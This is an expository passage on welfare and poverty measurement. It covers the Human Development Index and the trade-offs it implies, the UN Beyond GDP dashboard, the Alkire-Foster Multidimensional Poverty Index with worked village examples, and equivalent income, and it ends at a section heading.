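Let *L* be life expectancy and *y* be income per person. One more year of life raises the health score by a proportion of 1 ÷ (*L* − 20). A small change in income, Δ*y*, changes the income score by a proportion of (Δ*y* ÷ *y*) ÷ ln(*y*/100). The index stays the same when a loss in one proportion matches a gain in the other. Setting them equal gives

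value of a year = *y* × ln(*y*/100) ÷ (*L* − 20)

Education drops out because it hasn't changed. Here are the results for an invented very poor country and for three real ones in 2023:

| Country | Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year | Share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | $700 | 58 | $36 | 5% |
| Benin | $3,806 | 60.8 | $340 | 9% |
| Costa Rica | $23,417 | 80.8 | $2,100 | 9% |
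| Kuwait | $56,612 | 80.4 | $5,940 | 10% |

By this formula, a year of life in Kuwait is worth about 17 times as much income as a year of life in Benin. For a country above the $75,000 ceiling, extra income doesn't count, so no amount of it can make up for a lost year of life.

Martin Ravallion, then the director of research at the World Bank, centred his criticism on these rates. In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, he complained that the Human Development Reports had never discussed them explicitly. He estimated that the 2010 index valued a year of life at about 50 cents in Zimbabwe and almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income was $176, just above the index's minimum of $163. Its income score was therefore close to zero, so a few extra cents raised it by a large proportion. Economic growth of 0.3 percent would have offset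 the loss of a year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe's index score.

Before 2010, a year of life was worth about 10 percent of income everywhere in the index, which for Zimbabwe would have been about $18. The 2010 change was meant to stop countries from neglecting their weakest dimension, but it made longevity count for much less in the poorest countries. UNDP has since lowered the minimum income to $100, which reduces the problem. With Zimbabwe's 2010 figures, a year of life would now be worth about $3.70.

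The formula puts a very high value on schooling. In Benin, one more year of mean schooling raises the index as much as a 31 percent increase in income per person, or about $1,170. Economists usually find that a year of school raises a worker's earnings by roughly 10 percent. Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, also found that the index valued schooling at many times its economic return. Schooling is valuable for more than earnings, so some gap is reasonable. But if Benin gained a year of mean schooling and lost three years of life expectancy, its HDI would rise slightly, and it is hard to believe that people there would consider this an improvement.

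The economist Sudhir Anand objected to the geometric mean for a different reason. According to *The Value of a Life-Year and the Intuition of Universality*, he held that an extra year of life should have the same value in a rich country as in a poor one. Under the old formula, an extra year added 0.0056 points to any country's score. Under the new one, it adds 0.0042 in Benin and 0.0047 in Kuwait. But in dollars, even the old formula made a year worth more in Kuwait, where 10 percent of income is a much larger sum than in Benin.

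### The authors' reply

Francisco Rodríguez, who led research for the Human Development Reports, defended the index. According to Ravallion (2010) in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, Rodríguez argued that the money values have no bearing on the index and that calculating them at all is "incorrect".

There is a serious argument for this. UNDP treats each score as a stand-in for capabilities and includes income because of what people can do with it. A dollar enables people to do much more in Benin than in Kuwait, so it takes fewer dollars in Benin to match the capabilities that go with a year of life. On this reading, a low dollar figure reflects the scarcity of money in Benin, not a judgment that lives there are worth less.

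Ravallion replied that Rodríguez had also criticised the old index for assuming constant trade-offs between the dimensions. If the old formula's trade-offs are a fair reason to reject it, it is fair to examine the new formula's trade-offs too. Ravallion has the stronger argument. A minister in a poor country who wants a higher score has to choose between clinics and economic growth, and the formula rewards each at a definite rate, whatever its authors intended. The argument about capabilities could justify a low rate for poor countries, but the authors would have to show that 50 cents was about right. That figure resulted from where they had set the minimum income.

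Ravallion's own solution was to use a family of indices developed by the economist Satya Chakravarty, which adjust each dimension separately, so that gains from a low level count for more, and then take the ordinary average. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* finds that these indices have more sensible trade-offs than the HDI but rank countries less sensibly. It traces each fault to an assumption and shows how to build an index that avoids both. This is progress, but users still have to decide which trade-offs and rankings are sensible.

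The choice of weights matters most for countries with similar scores. UNDP's *HDR25 Statistical Annex HDI Table* (2025) gives Brunei 0.837 and Costa Rica 0.833. Income in Brunei is more than three times as high, but Costa Ricans live five and a half years longer, so neither country dominates the other. If income had a weight of 30 percent instead of a third, with the rest split equally between health and education, Costa Rica would rank above Brunei.

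### What national averages hide

Pogge has two objections to the HDI that don't depend on its weights. One is that national averages hide how income, health and schooling are distributed within a country. The index uses the logarithm of average income, not the average of each person's log income, so it rises by the same amount whoever in the country gets an extra dollar. If Ana, Ben and Cem were a country, a raise of 3,000 for either Ben or Cem would lift average income by 1,000.

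UNDP answers this objection with a second index, the Inequality-adjusted HDI, which reduces a country's score on each dimension according to how unequal its people are in that dimension. The reduction is 1 minus the ratio of the geometric mean to the ordinary mean. For two people with incomes of 4,000 and 16,000, the geometric mean is 8,000 and the ordinary mean is 10,000, so the reduction is 20 percent. In Nepal in 2023, the reductions were 15 percent for life expectancy, 40 percent for education and 32 percent for income. Together they lowered the country's overall score from 0.622 to 0.437.

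Pogge also objects that the HDI averages each dimension across the population before it combines the dimensions, so nobody can tell from it whether the people with poor health are also the people with low incomes. In the two invented countries below, each group is a third of the population.

| | Country P: health, education, income | Country Q: health, education, income |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 |
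| Group 2 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.9 |
| Group 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6 |

Every dimension averages 0.6 in both countries, so both have an HDI of 0.60. Adjusting for inequality also gives them equal values, because the same three scores occur in each dimension. But in P a third of the people have the lowest score in every dimension, while in Q everyone does well in one dimension and badly in another. Combining each person's scores before averaging across people would show this difference, giving 0.30 to the members of P's group 3 and about 0.55 to everyone in Q.

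UNDP concedes that its adjusted index misses overlapping inequalities. To include them, it would need health, education and income figures for the same people from a single survey, and many countries have no such survey. UNDP does have a poverty index that counts overlapping deprivations household by household.

This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the HDI to assess justice. Wolff and de-Shalit identify the worst off by looking for disadvantages that fall on the same people, which the HDI can't detect. The index can show that Nepal has less schooling than Costa Rica, but not who in Nepal needs help most.

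### Thirty-one indicators and no total

The expert group of 2026 started from the same complaint as Haq. World leaders had asked for alternatives to GDP in the Pact for the Future, an agreement of 2024, and the Secretary-General appointed 14 experts, with the economists Kaushik Basu and Nora Lustig in the chair. High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP's *Counting What Counts* (2026) is the result. Its dashboard has four parts:

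| Part | Indicators | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational principles | 5 | Deaths in conflict, discrimination, greenhouse gas emissions |
| Current well-being | 14 | Household income, healthy life expectancy, loneliness, air quality |
| Equity and inclusion | 6 | Wealth share of the richest 1%, women's hourly pay relative to men's |
| Sustainability and resilience | 6 | Trust in other people, environmental assets |

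The dashboard is much more sensitive than the HDI, which includes nothing about violence, inequality or the environment. It also covers how people feel, through life satisfaction and loneliness. The experts warn that some human rights violations, such as torture and forced disappearances, can't be meaningfully reduced to numbers. They want qualitative monitoring to accompany the human rights indicators, so in that respect they are proposing a mixed measure.

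Close to half of the indicators come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members set for 2030, so many countries already collect the data. Data for the other indicators can be poor. Several indicators are two to four years out of date when published. Nearly 80 percent of countries have figures on violence against women by their partners, but only for 2018, so nobody can use them to see whether this violence is declining.

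The experts do not rank countries overall because, they write, there is no universally agreed method for combining dimensions, and different assumptions can lead to "markedly different results". They call the HDI's equal weights transparent and easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary". Their mandate also discouraged an overall ranking, since it called for "country-owned" indicators, and governments may add their own dimensions. Even so, the experts expect comparisons between countries on separate dimensions to encourage improvement, and they want the UN to assess every country each year, mainly by its progress over time.

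Dominance would rank few pairs of countries on these 31 indicators. If the indicators were independent, one country would dominate the other in about one pair in a billion, and the UN's 193 members form fewer than 19,000 pairs. Real indicators tend to be positively correlated, which makes dominance more common, but some are negatively correlated. UNDP's *Global Human Development Progress Derailed, UN Development Programme warns* notes that richer countries emit more greenhouse gas per person. A rich country that does better than a poor one on the other 30 indicators will therefore often fail to dominate it.

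### The search for a headline

The experts acknowledge that a dashboard can't show whether a country is better off overall when one indicator improves and another gets worse. They admit that GDP's narrowness is also a strength, because a single figure is easy to compare across countries and years. They therefore recommend developing a few headline numbers to publish alongside GDP. They couldn't agree on any, so they describe two possibilities instead.

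The simpler of these adjusts household income for inequality. It raises the figure for countries that are more equal than a fixed reference level and lowers it for those that are less equal. The experts leave the formula open. One could, for example, multiply income by (1 − *G*) ÷ (1 − *R*), where *G* is the country's Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality from 0 to 1) and *R* is the reference level. With *R* at 0.36, a country with an income of 20,000 and a Gini of 0.40 would get 18,750. A slightly poorer country with an income of 19,000 and a Gini of 0.30 would overtake it with about 20,800. Most countries already have the necessary data, but the result would not measure health or schooling.

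The broader option also lowers the score when a country falls short of a benchmark in health, environmental quality or other dimensions. The weights would come from people's own preferences. Fleurbaey, who proposed a similar solution to the problem of weighting Rawls's primary goods, advised the group and helped to develop this index. Its advantage over the HDI is that its designers would have to state and defend the value of a year of life in terms of income, which Ravallion had to work out for the HDI. The experts say that research already offers such values for life expectancy but not yet for several other dimensions.

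Governments are divided in the same way as the experts. Spain, which was guiding the talks among member states, invited comments in July and received more than 160 submissions. According to the paper that followed in September, some contributors wanted no headline number, some wanted a few, and others wanted a single composite index (United Nations, 2026). The talks resumed in November under Spain and Malaysia to negotiate a General Assembly resolution.

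### What a dashboard leaves to its readers

The United Kingdom already has a system much like the one the experts recommend. Its Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes 59 measures of national well-being once a year and seven headline measures every quarter. The headlines remain separate, so there is no overall score. ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) gave these main results in September:

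| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GDP per head | Up in the short and long term |
| Share of energy from low-carbon sources | Up in the short and long term |
| People with low life satisfaction | Fewer than five years ago |
| Trust in the government | Unchanged, at about 1 in 4 |
| Trust in other people | Broadly stable over the year |
| Young people not in education, work or training | Worse |
| People's reports of their own health | Worse |

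The statisticians concluded that progress had "not been consistent". To judge whether life in Britain is getting better, a reader has to decide whether higher output and cleaner energy outweigh worse health and more idle young people. The five-year comparison also makes the present look better than it otherwise would, because the earlier figures include part of the COVID-19 pandemic, when more people were unhappy.

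Three measures improved, two stayed about the same and two got worse. Counting these results as modest progress gives every measure the same weight, though nobody has argued that trust in other people matters exactly as much as health. Counting the indicators in the UN dashboard the same way would give current well-being 45 percent of the total weight, because it has 14 of the 31 indicators. Deaths in war would count as much as computer skills. Whoever chooses the indicators therefore has some influence over the conclusion, even without publishing any weights.

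Politicians can also choose which rows to quote. A British minister could truthfully cite GDP and life satisfaction, and an opponent health and youth unemployment. With a composite index, both would have to start from the same total, though they could still attack its weights. But voters on each side can see from the separate figures what has gone wrong, while a health minister can't tell from a fall of 0.01 in an index whether to do anything.

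### Whether a single ranking gets results

Haq bet that one number would get attention that a table could not. The coverage of UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) suggests that he was at least partly right. Most of the report is about people's relationship with nature, but many newspapers led with the rankings. Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026) put the rank in its headline and listed Iceland (0.975), Norway (0.973) and Switzerland (0.971) as the highest-ranked countries. In Norway, Zachrisen's *Global utvikling i krabbegir* (2026) began with South Sudan, which ranked last of 193 countries with an HDI of 0.410.

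Some of this attention goes to differences that hardly matter. India's score rose from 0.699 to 0.700, which moved it into the "high" category for the first time. Open Magazine's *What Does India's New HDI Status Mean?* (2026) called this a milestone, but under the 2025 formula, a gain of less than three months in life expectancy would raise India's score by 0.001. Makhana Mornings' *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) more carefully noted that India was still in 127th place and that inequality reduces its score by about 30 percent. The world's score also rose by 0.001, and that small rise is significant because the average before 2020 was about 0.005 a year. UNDP now expects the world to reach the "very high" threshold around 2060 instead of 2030.

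These stories show that journalists like rankings, but they don't show that journalists would have ignored a dashboard, and they aren't evidence about policy. The best-studied case of a ranking affecting policy is the World Bank's *Doing Business*, which scored countries on how easy it was to run a company there. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that governments changed their business rules with the ranking in mind. India's government, for instance, aimed to reach the top 50. A ranking that governments care about also gives them a reason to interfere with it, and the Bank ended the series in 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia and other countries. The HDI may be much harder to climb on purpose, because life expectancy changes slowly, whereas a government can rewrite a company law in a year.

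The HDI's history is also a reason not to expect too much from a single number. The HDI has been published for more than 35 years, yet international lenders still classify countries and allocate cheap loans mainly by national income. The expert group attributes the continued use of GDP partly to the appeal of one familiar figure, but also to GDP's place in laws and budgets, the number of competing alternatives and weak political incentives to change.

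The group's examples of lasting influence are mostly dashboards that governments built into their routines. New Zealand and Ireland have used well-being measures in their budgets, the Netherlands reports on them to parliament, and Treasury guidance lets British officials use them when appraising spending. The examples rest on the group's own judgement of what worked, not on studies comparing similar countries with and without a dashboard. But they suggest that a measure's influence depends more on whether a finance ministry must use it than on whether it has one value or 59.

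## The Multidimensional Poverty Index

Unlike the HDI, UNDP's Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) takes account of whether the same people lack several things at once. Statisticians score each household on everything it lacks before adding up the results across households. In *Analyzing Multidimensional Well-Being*, Chakravarty (2018) calls indices built this way "individualistic".

The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised the method. Since 2010, UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative (OPHI), a research centre that Alkire leads, have used it for a global index.

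### From a list of deprivations to one number

Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, set out a method with these steps:

1. Choose indicators, such as schooling and drinking water, and a cutoff for each. A household below the cutoff is deprived in that indicator.
2. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
3. Add up the weights of the indicators in which a household is deprived. The total is its deprivation score.
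4. Choose a second cutoff, this time for the score. Households at or above it count as poor.
5. Multiply the share of people who are poor (*H*) by the average score among the poor (*A*).

MPI = *H* × *A*

This gives the same result as adding up poor people's scores and dividing by the total population.

Before Alkire and Foster, researchers mostly counted people as poor if they lacked any one thing on the list. With a long list, that can include most of a population. Requiring people to lack everything leaves out a destitute person who is healthy. Alkire and Foster allow any cutoff in between. Officials can set it by deciding how much deprivation is tolerable, or fit it to a budget. A ministry that can afford to help a tenth of the population could raise the cutoff until about a tenth count as poor.

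Multiplying by *A* makes the index respond when poor people become worse off. If a family that is already poor loses its water supply, *H* stays the same but *A* rises.

The method needs only a yes or no for each indicator, so it works with information that can be ranked but not measured. Researchers can agree that a flush toilet is better than a bucket without saying how much better. The index therefore avoids the problem with Rawls's authority scores, where renumbering the ranks changed who was worst off.

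### The global index and its latest results

The global index has ten indicators. Health, education and living standards each have a third of the weight.

| Indicator | A household is deprived if | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Nutrition | Anyone under 70 with nutritional data is undernourished | 1/6 |
| Child mortality | A child under 18 died in the past five years | 1/6 |
| Years of schooling | No eligible member has completed six years | 1/6 |
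| School attendance | A child is out of school before the age for finishing class eight | 1/6 |
| Cooking fuel | It cooks with dung, wood, charcoal or coal | 1/18 |
| Sanitation | It has no adequate toilet, or shares one with other households | 1/18 |
| Drinking water | Safe water is unavailable or at least 30 minutes away, round trip | 1/18 |
| Electricity | It has none | 1/18 |
| Housing | The floor, roof or walls are of inadequate materials | 1/18 |
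| Assets | It has no car or truck, and at most one item from a list that includes a radio, a telephone and a bicycle | 1/18 |

A family counts as poor if it scores at least one third. A family with a child out of school, a dirt floor, a wood fire and no electricity scores 1/6 + 3/18 = 1/3, so it counts as poor.

Everyone in a household gets the same score. Alkire, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) 2025*, say that the available data required this and acknowledge that it hides differences within the household. If a daughter is undernourished and her brother is well fed, both count as deprived in nutrition.

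The index also doesn't measure differences above its cutoffs. Ana, Ben and Cem would probably all score zero, because Ben's illness isn't on the list and Cem can afford a bicycle and a telephone. That is reasonable for a measure of acute poverty, but it makes the index unsuitable for comparing people in a rich country.

UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) covers 108 countries with 6.3 billion people, of whom 1.2 billion, or 18.9 percent, are poor. Slightly more than half of the poor are children, and about half, 616 million, live in Sub-Saharan Africa. According to Annabaa's *الفقر متعدد الأبعاد.. 1.2 مليار إنسان يواجهون الحرمان من أساسيات الحياة*, an Arabic summary of the results, 534 million people are in severe poverty, meaning that they have a score of at least one half.

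UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the number of poor people rose by 51.5 million, the first increase since the index began. Not all of this increase reflects a change in how people live. Newer population estimates alone added 15.8 million in the 95 countries without a new survey. The other 35.7 million reflect changes in poverty rates, population shifts and differences in which indicators the surveys covered. In Angola and Zambia, the share of poor people fell but their number rose because the population grew. In Nigeria, both the share and the number rose.

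### Two villages with the same dashboard

An invented example shows what the index adds to a dashboard. Two villages each have four households of equal size. Four indicators, A to D, each have a weight of one sixth, and nobody is deprived on any other indicator.

| Household | Lacks in the first village | Lacks in the second village |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | A, B |
| 2 | A | A, B |
| 3 | A, B, C | A, C |
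| 4 | A, B, C, D | C, D |

In each village, three households lack A, two lack B, two lack C and one lacks D. A dashboard that lists the four indicators separately would therefore look the same for both.

With a cutoff of one third, the two villages have different index values. In the first village, households 3 and 4 are poor, with scores of 1/2 and 2/3. *H* is 0.5 and *A* is 0.583, so the index is 0.29. In the second village, every household scores one third, so *H* is 1, *A* is 0.33 and the index is 0.33. *H* and *A* are more informative than their product, because they show that only half of the first village is poor, compared with everyone in the second, but that its poor households are more deprived.

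The index ranks the second village as poorer, although the first has the most deprived household. Both villages have eight deprivations. In the second, all eight belong to poor households, but in the first, one belongs to household 2, which isn't poor, so the index doesn't count it. Concentrating the deprivations on fewer households has lowered the score.

This result depends on the cutoff:

| Cutoff | First village | Second village |
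|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1/3 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.29 | 0 |

At a cutoff of one sixth, every deprivation counts and the villages again have the same index value. At one half, the global index's cutoff for severe poverty, the first village is much poorer than the second. The severe poverty rate, which UNDP and OPHI publish alongside the index, therefore shows some of the concentration that the index misses.

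The cutoff also affects whom a government has most reason to help. If household 1 in the second village gets B, it is no longer poor and the village's index falls by 0.083. If household 4 in the first village gets D, it is still poor and the index falls by only 0.042. A minister who wanted each new tap or school place to lower the index as much as possible would start with households whose deprivation scores are at or just above the cutoff.

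### Making concentration count

One way to change this is to square each poor household's score before averaging, so that high scores count for more. The first village then gets 0.174 and the second 0.111, which reverses their order. Helping household 4 in the first village now lowers the index by 0.049, and helping household 1 in the second lowers it by 0.028.

The squared version cannot be broken down by indicator. In the ordinary index, a household that lacks A and B, each weighted 1/6, scores 2/6, and each indicator accounts for half of that. Squaring makes the score 4/36. Lacking only A would give 1/36, as would lacking only B. The remaining 2/36 comes from lacking both, so it cannot be attributed to either indicator alone.

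No index can both be a sum of separate amounts for each indicator and respond to how concentrated deprivation is among the poor. Suppose one poor household lacks A and B and another lacks A, B, C and D. If the second household gains C and the first loses it, the first lacks A, B and C and the second lacks A, B and D. Deprivation is now less concentrated, but both households are still poor and the total for each indicator is the same, so an index that adds up separate amounts for each indicator can't change.

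A health department could act on a breakdown of poverty by dimension, but not on a squared total. Alkire and Foster applied their method to a 2004 survey of 45,884 American adults, using income, health, health insurance and schooling, and counted people as poor if they were deprived in at least two. Hispanic people were 37.5 percent of those below the income poverty line but 46.6 percent of the poor by this test. In the breakdown, insurance and schooling made up almost two thirds of poor Hispanic adults' deprivations and income only about a fifth, which explains the higher share.

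Alkire and Foster also have versions that measure how far people fall below each cutoff, so two years of schooling count as worse than five. One version gives extra weight to large shortfalls. But these versions need indicators with meaningful units, which most indicators in the global index lack. They also do not necessarily change when deprivations become more concentrated on the same people. Alkire and Foster prove only that spreading deprivations more evenly among the poor never makes their measures rise.

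The global index uses the ordinary formula, and the variance of poor people's scores is published as a separate figure. This is a sensible compromise, because the squared index equals *H* × (*A*² + variance) and readers who prefer it can approximate it from the published figures. In the first village, it is 0.5 × (0.340 + 0.007), or 0.174.

### Ravallion's objection

Ravallion, who criticised the HDI for the value it implied for a year of life, also doubts that any single index can sum up poverty. In *On multidimensional indices of poverty*, he argues for a credible set of separate measures instead. He accepts that some adding up will be necessary, but he would rather add up what people have, using prices where appropriate, than add up deprivations using weights an analyst has picked. He thinks the weights should ideally fit the choices that well-informed poor people would make.

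The weights in the global index are open to this criticism. The index gives each dimension a third of the weight and divides that equally among the dimension's indicators. The death of a child therefore counts for one sixth, the same as a dirt floor, cooking with wood and having no electricity combined, and a second death adds nothing. A household that has lost a child but lacks nothing else isn't counted as poor, while one that fails all six tests of living standards is. Alkire and colleagues defend the weights by saying that the three dimensions are roughly equally important, but that doesn't show that a child's death matters exactly three times as much as a dirt floor.

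Part of the reply is that prices have problems too. In Oxfam's *The co-creator of the UN’s new Multidimensional Poverty Index defends her new baby*, Alkire points out that even income poverty statistics rely on prices that are hard to set, such as those for housing. Alkire and Foster add that some of the things that matter may have no market, and that a price doesn't show how much a good does for a particular person. This is convincing for child mortality, which has no price, but less so for a radio or a bicycle.

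Alkire also says that adding up deprivations avoids the strong assumptions the HDI needs to add up achievements. It does avoid having to put years of schooling and litres of water on one scale. But the index still requires assumptions about how much one deprivation matters compared with another, which is what Ravallion objected to.

Alkire, Foster and the economist María Emma Santos make a better argument against relying on separate measures in *Where Did Identification Go?*, their 2011 reply to Ravallion. They object that he neglected the step of deciding who is poor. A list of separate totals can't do this, so a ministry with only the dashboard for the two villages wouldn't know about household 4.

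The ministry still might not need an index. It could add a row to the dashboard for the share of households that lack three or more things, which would be 50 percent in one village and zero in the other. This requires no multiplication, but counting deprivations gives them equal weights, and somebody has to choose the threshold of three. Ravallion can avoid a single total, but to find out which households have overlapping deprivations, he has to make some of the same choices.

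Alkire and Foster regard weights as value judgements that should stay open to public criticism. They quote Foster and Sen's view that weights need "reasonable public acceptance", though not a referendum. UNDP opens the global index's weights to criticism by printing them beside the indicators, but this does not show whether poor people would accept them.

### Whether the rankings survive other choices

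It would matter much less who chose the weights and cutoffs if most rankings stayed the same under any reasonable choice. This applies Sen's test for individuals to groups and countries.

Alkire and Foster's American example passes easily. With equal weights, the index for each group at every possible cutoff is:

| Deprivations needed to count as poor | Hispanic | African American | White |
|---|---|---|---|
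| 1 | 0.303 | 0.193 | 0.102 |
| 2 | 0.229 | 0.122 | 0.050 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.049 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.001 |

Alkire and Foster's table clearly shows more poverty among African Americans than among white people, although their text at one point says the reverse. At a cutoff of two, for each of the four indicators, the share of people who are both poor and deprived in that indicator is highest among Hispanic people and lowest among white people. Changing the weights therefore could not reverse the order, as long as the same people still count as poor. In health, however, the shares for Hispanic people and African Americans are very close, at 11.6 and 11.2 percent.

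Countries' scores are often much closer together. Alkire and colleagues compare Tanzania, where 47.2 percent of people are poor, with Senegal, where 45.1 percent are. The average score among the poor, called intensity, is 46.9 percent in Tanzania and 50.2 percent in Senegal. Tanzania is therefore poorer by headcount, but Senegal is poorer by the index, with 0.226 against 0.221. Alkire and colleagues fairly take this as a reason to include intensity, but the gap is only 0.005, so a modest change in the weights could easily reverse the order again.

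Alkire and Santos tested the original global index by giving each dimension in turn half the weight and the other two a quarter each. Most pairs of countries kept their order. This is somewhat reassuring, but many pairs would keep their order under almost any weights because poverty rates differ so widely. In Eswatini, for example, 8 percent of people are now poor, compared with 51.4 percent in Sub-Saharan Africa as a whole. The result for all pairs therefore shows little about countries that are close together in the ranking.

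Other researchers are more cautious. Gallegos et al. (2017) warn that rankings from measures that count deprivations typically depend on choices of method. Lasso de la Vega says the second cutoff makes comparisons more arbitrary, and works out conditions under which a ranking holds at every cutoff. In *Mashup Indices of Development*, Ravallion makes the broader complaint that when an index's makers are free to set many of its parts, it is often unclear how robust the resulting country rankings are.

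A publisher could respond by reporting only the comparisons that hold across an agreed range of weights and cutoffs, and leaving the other pairs unranked. Senegal and Tanzania might then share a band. The publisher would give up the complete ranking that newspapers like, but readers would know which differences they could rely on.

### Who can recompute the index

The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand for a village, but doing it for a country requires the survey records of each household. Many of these records are open to outsiders, since 95 of the 109 countries in the 2025 edition relied on two international programmes that allow open access, the Demographic and Health Surveys and UNICEF's Multiple Indicator Cluster Surveys. OPHI's team also uses a software package that anyone can download for free, though it runs only in Stata, a commercial statistics program.

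A trained researcher can therefore check the index against the household records, which most readers could not do with the HDI. But the supply of survey data is vulnerable. The United States stopped funding the Demographic and Health Surveys in January 2025, and their website returned that July only on an interim basis. The surveys behind the 2026 results date from 2014 to 2024–25, so a country's rank may reflect conditions from a decade ago.

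Comparisons between countries also depend on how researchers fill gaps in the data. Bangladesh's 2022 survey had no usable information on cooking fuel, so they divided that indicator's weight among the other five living-standards indicators. Most of UNICEF's surveys measure nutrition only for children under five. Where these surveys are used, a household without young children counts as adequately nourished even if the adults are undernourished. The researchers publish these rules, but the rules make some countries look less poor than they would with fuller data.

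Publicity is also different for a household than for a country. A neighbour can see a dirt floor or a wood fire, and an official could check most of the indicators in one visit. But nutrition has to be measured, and a family may not want to discuss a child's death with an official. The surveys cover only a sample of households, so they can show which regions need help most but not which family should get a grant.

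### National versions

Governments designing their own measures don't have to use the global list of indicators. *Normative Choices in Measurement Design* sets out the decisions they face, from the purpose and unit of analysis to the indicators, cutoffs, weights and poverty line. The purpose matters especially because it affects which indicators are useful. Electricity is a useful indicator for comparing Niger with Nepal, but it would identify almost nobody as deprived in a country where nearly every home has it.

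A 2004 law passed by Mexico's legislature listed what the country's official poverty measure had to cover, including income, schooling, health care, social security, housing and food. Coneval, the agency then responsible for the measure, had to turn the list into a formula. In a memo to Coneval, Alkire and Foster (2009) called their *H* × *A* formula a natural choice for adding up the results. Unlike the global index, Mexico's measure counts people as poor only if they have a low income and at least one of six social deprivations.

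In *April 2026 Update to the Multidimensional Poverty Measure*, Lara Ibarra, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe the World Bank's index, which has three dimensions: living on less than $3.00 a day, education and basic infrastructure. Unlike the UNDP index, it includes money and leaves out health. A family with enough income whose child has died can therefore be deprived under the UNDP index but not the World Bank's, and a government that dislikes its position in one ranking may be able to cite the other.

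El Salvador asked people in poor communities what poverty meant to them before it chose its indicators, and the official measure included insecurity from crime, which the global index doesn't cover. This comes closer to Ravallion's demand that poor people's own judgements should guide the weights, at least in deciding which indicators get any weight. But El Salvador's figure can't be compared with Mexico's, and letting each government choose its indicators also allows it to favour those it expects to improve. A list fixed in law, like Mexico's, makes this harder, but is also harder to update once nearly everyone meets one of the standards.

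## Equivalent income and life satisfaction

Equivalent income and life satisfaction are both single numbers meant to reflect a person's whole situation, and both depend on what people tell researchers about themselves. With either measure, each person decides how much the different parts of their life count. El Salvador, by contrast, applied the same list of poverty indicators to everyone, though it consulted poor communities before choosing them.

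### Income with full health

A person's equivalent income is the income that, together with full health, she would find exactly as good as her present life. Ana has an income of 30,000 and fairly good health. If she would give up at most 1,000 a year to be fully healthy, her equivalent income is 29,000. Ben has 40,000 but is much less healthy. If he would give up 12,000, his equivalent income is 28,000, which puts him below Ana even though he earns 10,000 more. (The equivalence scales that statisticians use to compare households of different sizes are a separate matter.)

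Researchers can include friendships or job security in the same way, by asking what income a person would accept if these were also as good as possible. Fleurbaey's index of primary goods is similar, but it scales a whole bundle of goods up and down rather than income alone.

The measure's main attraction is that it follows each person's own priorities. Adler and Decancq (2021), in *Well-Being Measurement*, imagine Philippe, who prefers his present life to the one a policy would give him. A planner who gives the new life a higher score is substituting her judgement for his, and they think this violates his autonomy. But researchers may first correct preferences that rest on misinformation, and perhaps discard sadistic ones, so someone still has to judge when a person's preferences are mistaken.

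Using full health as the standard is also a choice, and a different standard can change the ranking. If the standard were Ben's own health, 0.5, his equivalent income would be his actual income of 40,000. Ana would need more than her present income, say 34,000, to accept health that poor, so she would now rank below him. Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation Methods and Equivalent Income*, treat the choice of standard as an ethical one that data cannot settle. Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, offer a reason for full health. People who meet the standard are compared by income alone, so the standard should be a condition in which that seems fair. It seems fairer for two healthy people than for two sick ones, who may mind the same illness to different degrees.

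The hard part is finding out what people would give up. Economists often infer preferences from people's choices, but nobody gets to choose between poor health at one salary and full health at another. Researchers can ask people directly in surveys, but Da Costa and colleagues list several problems: some people refuse on principle to put a price on health, some overstate their figure to influence a decision, and some give the same sum for a small improvement as for a large one. The wording of the question and the first figure mentioned can also affect the answers.

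### When people can't name a figure

Ben may not know what full health is worth to him. Suppose he is sure he would give up 5,000 for it and sure he would not give up more than 12,000, but is unsure about the sums in between. His equivalent income is then a range from 28,000 to 35,000. Ana's 29,000 falls inside that range, so ranking the two requires a rule for turning his range into a single number.

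Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, ask which rules are acceptable. They propose four conditions, or axioms:

1. People with the same range get the same score.
2. If both ends of one person's range are at least as high as another's, her score is at least as high.
3. A rise at one end of the range can cancel out a fall at the other, at a fixed rate that is the same for everyone.
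4. If the range shrinks to a single figure, that figure is the score.

They prove that only one kind of rule satisfies all four:

score = (1 − *u*) × lower bound + *u* × upper bound

Here *u* is a weight between 0 and 1. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested a rule of this form in 1951 for decisions in which people know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. Ben's score is 28,000 + 7,000*u*, so he ranks above Ana only if *u* is more than one seventh. An office that uses the lower bound would rank him below her, while one that uses the midpoint would score him at 31,500 and rank him well above her.

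The third axiom contributes most to the result, because it already assumes a fixed rate of exchange between the two ends of a range. With *u* at 0.25, for example, a range from 20,000 to 40,000 scores 25,000, and so does a range from 24,000 to 28,000. An office might reasonably want a less uniform rule, because it could care a great deal whether a person's true figure is 5,000 or 10,000 and very little whether it is 50,000 or 55,000. Burone and Decancq say they exclude such rules for simplicity. Allowing them would only add to the choices an office has to make, so it wouldn't undermine their main conclusion that no way of turning ranges into a complete ranking is neutral.

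### The Dutch survey

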